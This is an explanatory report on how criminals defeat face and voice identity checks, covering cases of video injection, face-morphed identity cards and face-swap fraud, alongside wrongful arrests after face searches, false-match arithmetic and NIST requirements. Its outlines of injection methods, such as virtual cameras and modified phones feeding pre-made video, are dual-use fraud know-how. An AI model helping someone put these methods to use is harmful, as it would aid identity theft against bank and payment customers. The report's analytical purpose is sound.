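Criminals have repeatedly got past face checks at banks, payment services and a government tax platform. In the cases that police and courts have described, they mostly used simpler methods than researchers used in attack experiments. They submitted a video of the victim, or forged the identity card that the system compared with their own face. Police have also arrested innocent people after face searches, because officers treated a mistaken match as an identification.

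### How injection attacks work

When a phone app checks a face, it takes pictures with the camera, tests whether they show a live person and compares the face with a stored photograph. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the app false pictures, which then go through the test and the comparison. One method is to install a virtual camera, a program that the app accepts as the phone's real camera.

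Comparing faces does not prevent these attacks, according to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set requirements for online identity checks in US federal services. If the false video shows the right person, a match is the correct result. Liveness checks give some protection because the video has to pass them too, but NIST does not consider them sufficient.

Prosecutors in Shanghai described an early case, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. Two people surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had operated since 2018, bought high-definition photographs and personal details on the black market. An app turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. During the facial recognition check, a modified phone kept its camera off and sent the video to the tax platform. This let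 the pair's shell company issue fake invoices that prosecutors valued at 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million).

Injection also avoids problems that weaken printed patterns, such as poor colours, blur and changing light. An attacker who controls the video feed could submit an image altered pixel by pixel, as in the digital experiments, though video compression might disturb very small changes. Wu and Zhou did not need such changes, because a picture of the victim already matches the victim.

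In October 2024 a court in Nanjing sentenced a man named Fu to four and a half years in prison, according to CCTV News' *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025). He had illegally obtained more than 1.95 million pieces of personal information and used face-swapping software to enter 23 people's payment accounts. He changed the passwords and linked phone numbers of five victims, and bought two phones for a total of 15,996 yuan with one victim's bank card.

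Fu tried several payment platforms but got into only one. A prosecutor said that this platform let users change their password after a face check alone, and that a second kind of check would have stopped him. CCTV News does not say whether he injected the video or showed it to the camera. In either case, the platform's rules mattered more than how accurately it matched faces.

Some criminals make fake face-check videos for other people. Sellers in Guangzhou received prison sentences and fines for a trade that let buyers create such videos, according to BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users*. A network in Qingdao made more than 50,000 videos of moving faces before police broke it up, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), a machine-written summary.

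### Forged cards that match the forger

In April 2025 Hong Kong police announced the arrest of eight people accused of opening bank accounts with other people's lost identity cards (South China Morning Post, *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring*). According to a police account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, the group used at least 21 cards to make 44 applications, 30 of which succeeded.

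In half of the successful applications, the group had used AI to merge the scammer's face with the cardholder's. A merged face can resemble two people closely enough for a face-matching system to accept either. In the other half, the group had replaced the photograph on the card with one of the scammer.

The matcher could not have caught the simple replacements, because the card and the selfie showed the same person. The banks needed a trustworthy photograph of the real cardholder to detect the fraud. Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the South China Morning Post that banks had no way to verify the faces of all Hong Kong residents.

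Hong Kong police have described similar schemes with much larger sums. The South China Morning Post reported that they arrested 22 people who allegedly began merging faces on lost cards in September 2024 and laundered more than HK$190 million. In the same newspaper, Danny Mok reported on a syndicate that allegedly used pre-recorded footage to pass digital banks' face checks and laundered HK$274 million. These are police allegations, and the sums include all the money that passed through the accounts.

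### Counting attempts and successes

Few reports state how often the fraudsters failed. An exception is a 2023 case in Hong Kong. RTHK (2023), the city's public broadcaster, described it as the first time police there had caught fraudsters using face-swapping to take out loans. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that the group made up to 90 loan applications and obtained four loans, worth HK$200,000 in total. The group also opened 54 bank accounts.

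About 4% of the loan applications succeeded, compared with 68% of the 44 account applications in the 2025 case. Neither figure measures how often the face check failed, because a lender may refuse a loan over the applicant's income, and a bank may refuse an account over an address. Police also learn about a group's attempts only after catching it.

Figures from companies that sell protection are even harder to interpret. iProov, a vendor of face checks, advertises a "1,151% surge in iOS injection attacks", meaning attacks on iPhones and iPads, but gives no starting number. The increase could be from 100 attacks to 1,251 or from 100,000 to 1,251,000. A vendor also sees only the attacks that its customers face and its software detects, and it benefits if buyers are worried.

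| Figure | Who supplied it | Number of attempts given? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bank accounts opened, reported in Hong Kong in 2025 | Police | Yes, 44 |
| More than 50,000 fake face videos, reported in Qingdao in 2026 | Police, through a machine-written summary | No |
| 1,151% more injection attacks on iPhones and iPads | Vendor | No |

These figures cannot be added together, because one counts accounts, another counts videos and the third is a percentage. The figure of 50,000 videos is not a count of successful frauds. There is no count of all the face checks by banks and payment platforms, so the share that were fraudulent is unknown.

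Victims often can't tell how a fraud worked. In June 2021 a Beijing resident named Li lost 430,000 yuan from an account whose transfers were supposed to require a face check, according to Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022). A caller posing as a police officer had persuaded her to move the money into the account. Li couldn't see what pictures the bank's system had received. Many such losses may therefore never be recorded as attacks on face recognition.

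### Wrongful arrests after a face search

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests that followed a face recognition match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*, a September 2026 article based partly on Fox News. The US count was at least 15 in June, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. The table describes four cases, based largely on lawsuits filed by the people arrested.

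| Person, state and year of arrest | Source of the match | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Killinger, Nevada, 2023 | A casino's system for recognising banned visitors | Valid identification in another name |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | Grainy footage from a restaurant | He lived more than 300 miles away |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | A face search in a cheque fraud case | He was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque |
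| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | A photograph on a fake identity card | She was about 1,200 miles away |

Lipps spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors in North Dakota dropped the charges. Police in Fargo had asked the neighbouring West Fargo force to use its licence for Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Police searched with the photograph on the thief's fake card instead of surveillance footage, so even a perfect match would have identified the thief only if the card showed the thief's own face.

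West Fargo police reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because no other evidence supported it. Lipps alleges that the Fargo detective presented the match as an identification without checking her travel or financial records. The city admitted investigative errors in March 2026, but police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

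An officer in Reno arrested Killinger, who was carrying a driving licence with his photograph. The officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the motor vehicle department, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened because it required corroboration.

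A federal judge reached a similar conclusion in Osorio's case in November 2026. He ruled that the US constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit against the detective continue but does not decide it.

The 16 known arrests are a minimum. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represent Dillon, says that some police deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. A defendant who never learns of a face search can't challenge it. Killinger's lawyers allege thousands of unlawful arrests in Reno, but an arrest can be unlawful even if the software identified the right person, so this is not a count of false matches. Without the total number of searches and resulting arrests, nobody can calculate how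 often a search leads to the arrest of an innocent person.

### Why a large gallery produces false leads

NIST's guidelines require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better when a program compares one person with one claimed identity. Suppose police used a program that only just met this requirement to search a gallery of 12 million people. If the suspect were not in the gallery, the expected number of false matches would be

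12,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,200

The table gives the same calculation for stricter thresholds.

| False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches in one search |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 12 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.012 (about one in every 83 searches) |
| 1 in 12 billion | 0.001 (one in every 1,000 searches) |

A search with a strict threshold may return nothing if the picture is blurred or badly lit. The operator can then relax the threshold or ask for a ranked list of possible matches.

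Suppose the operator relaxes the threshold to one false match in a million comparisons, and the suspect's own photograph then has an 80% chance of passing. If the suspect is in the gallery in half of all searches, an average search returns 12 strangers and 0.4 suspects. About 3% of the names returned are right, even though each comparison with a stranger has a 99.9999% chance of being correct. The real number of strangers would depend on who is in the gallery, because false match rates differ between groups of people.

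A ranked list is no safer, because someone always comes first even if the suspect isn't in the gallery. Dillon was on a list of possible matches from a Florida police system. At its peak in 2021, that system held tens of millions of photographs, more than the gallery in this example.

The search also selects the strangers who look most like the suspect. An officer who then compares the two photographs is likely to see a resemblance, so the comparison is a weak second check. Phone, travel or bank records are better evidence because they don't depend on appearance.

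### Cloned voices and voice commands

A bank that identifies callers by voice uses speaker recognition, so a cloned voice has to produce an embedding close to the customer's.

Injection is probably easier by telephone than through a banking app, because a caller can feed synthetic speech straight into the line and the bank can do little to check whether it came from a microphone. NIST counts voice patterns as biometrics, so its limits on false matches and fakes also apply when a service collects voices remotely to establish people's identity.

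Misuse of a voice assistant depends mainly on speech recognition. The attacker needs the device to carry out a command, and has to sound like the owner only if the device checks who is speaking. Bank fraud with a cloned voice therefore wouldn't be evidence that criminals use the hidden commands researchers have demonstrated.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

At a research seminar in July 2022, several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". This prompted Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues to look for evidence of what attackers do (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023). In the AI Incident Database, they found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. The search was not limited to pictures, so it also found no crime committed with a recording designed to mislead a speech recogniser. It may have missed attacks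 that use ultrasonic commands, because a recogniser transcribes these correctly and so is not misled.

Researchers examined a detector, already in use, of phishing websites, which are fake pages that imitate a company to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at 100 of the others.

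The attackers used tricks that were decades old. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists 25 restyled company names, 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones. These tricks fooled the part of the detector that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts still caught the pages.

This sample can't show that nobody used gradients, because it contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. Adversarial examples often make a detector confident in the wrong answer, and pages that did so would not have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this limitation, and their presentation ends with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

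Their argument about cost does not depend on the sample. An attacker normally chooses the cheapest method that works, and a model is usually only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defence, for example, has several layers. The first layers block repeated trial inputs, and the system delays its results, so an attacker can't easily learn from each attempt.

Researchers usually measure how much effort an attack takes by the number of trial inputs, which leaves out human work. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 trial inputs but submitted last. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of the subject. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

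The Hong Kong fraud fits the argument that attackers prefer the easiest method. If a fraudster can open 15 bank accounts by pasting a new photograph on an identity card, he has little reason to study the bank's face-recognition network. But his choice doesn't show that the network would withstand a gradient attack. Better checks of identity cards would make pasting photographs less attractive.

The main objection to the incident search is that organisations may not notice these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a study of 28 organisations, found that security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. When a designed image succeeds, the log may show only an ordinary accepted user. The Shanghai fraud became known in detail because a suspect explained it.

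*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners to estimate how many incidents never reached the media. It concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than other security incidents. The survey could not count attacks that practitioners failed to notice.

Researchers also carried out some of the attacks described as real. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases and separated out those where academics had attacked real products without malice. Such cases show that an attack is possible, but not that a criminal would find it worthwhile.

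In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, still stated that there was no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade detection. It cited Apruzzese and colleagues for this and did not make a new search, so it adds little to the evidence.

### What the standards require

NIST added controls for injection attacks and forged media in its 2025 guidelines. The table gives the main requirements for organisations that use biometrics to establish a person's identity. The guidelines do not cover police searches.

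| What testers measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| False matches between two people | At most 1 in 10,000 comparisons |
| False non-matches | At most 1 in 100 comparisons |
| False alarms when searching a gallery | At most 1 in 1,000 searches |
| Fakes accepted in remote checks | Fewer than 7 in 100 attempts |
| Results for each demographic group | At most 25% worse than for the whole population |
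| Missed injected or forged media | No fixed limit, but the provider must document the miss rate |

The gallery requirement accounts for size because testers must use a gallery at least 90% as large as the one in operation. With 12 million people in the gallery, the requirement is about 1.2 million times as strict per comparison as the one-to-one requirement. An organisation also can't refuse to enrol someone because of a gallery match until a person has reviewed the match.

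The limit for fakes is much looser than the limit for strangers who show their own faces. It applies to the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attempts with a fake that get an impostor through. A system that accepted one stranger in 10,000 and just under 7% of fakes could meet both limits, and a fake would then succeed nearly 700 times as often as a stranger's own face.

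Tests of these fakes must follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for presentation attack detection. NIST requires organisations to guard against injection by looking for virtual cameras and altered phones, checking the submitted pictures for signs of forgery and protecting the connection that carries them. It recommends, but does not require, confirming that a trusted device supplied the pictures. An employee who conducts the check by video must also make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. A video prepared in advance is unlikely to include the right response, but software that swaps faces live might produce it.

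The European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers tests of injection detection. The vendor iProov (2025) announced that its product had reached the highest tier in a test by an accredited laboratory. iProov also claims that the specification is the only testing standard designed specifically for this purpose. In 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, turned NIST's requirements into criteria that assessors can check, according to Biometric Update.

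NIST's requirements for biometrics and injected media set no separate limit for patterns, such as the printed glasses, that are designed to exploit a particular model. Providers must test their forgery detection against available fakes, which may differ from those an attacker would design after studying the product. NIST recommends, but does not require, that organisations have independent testers try to defeat their fraud controls.
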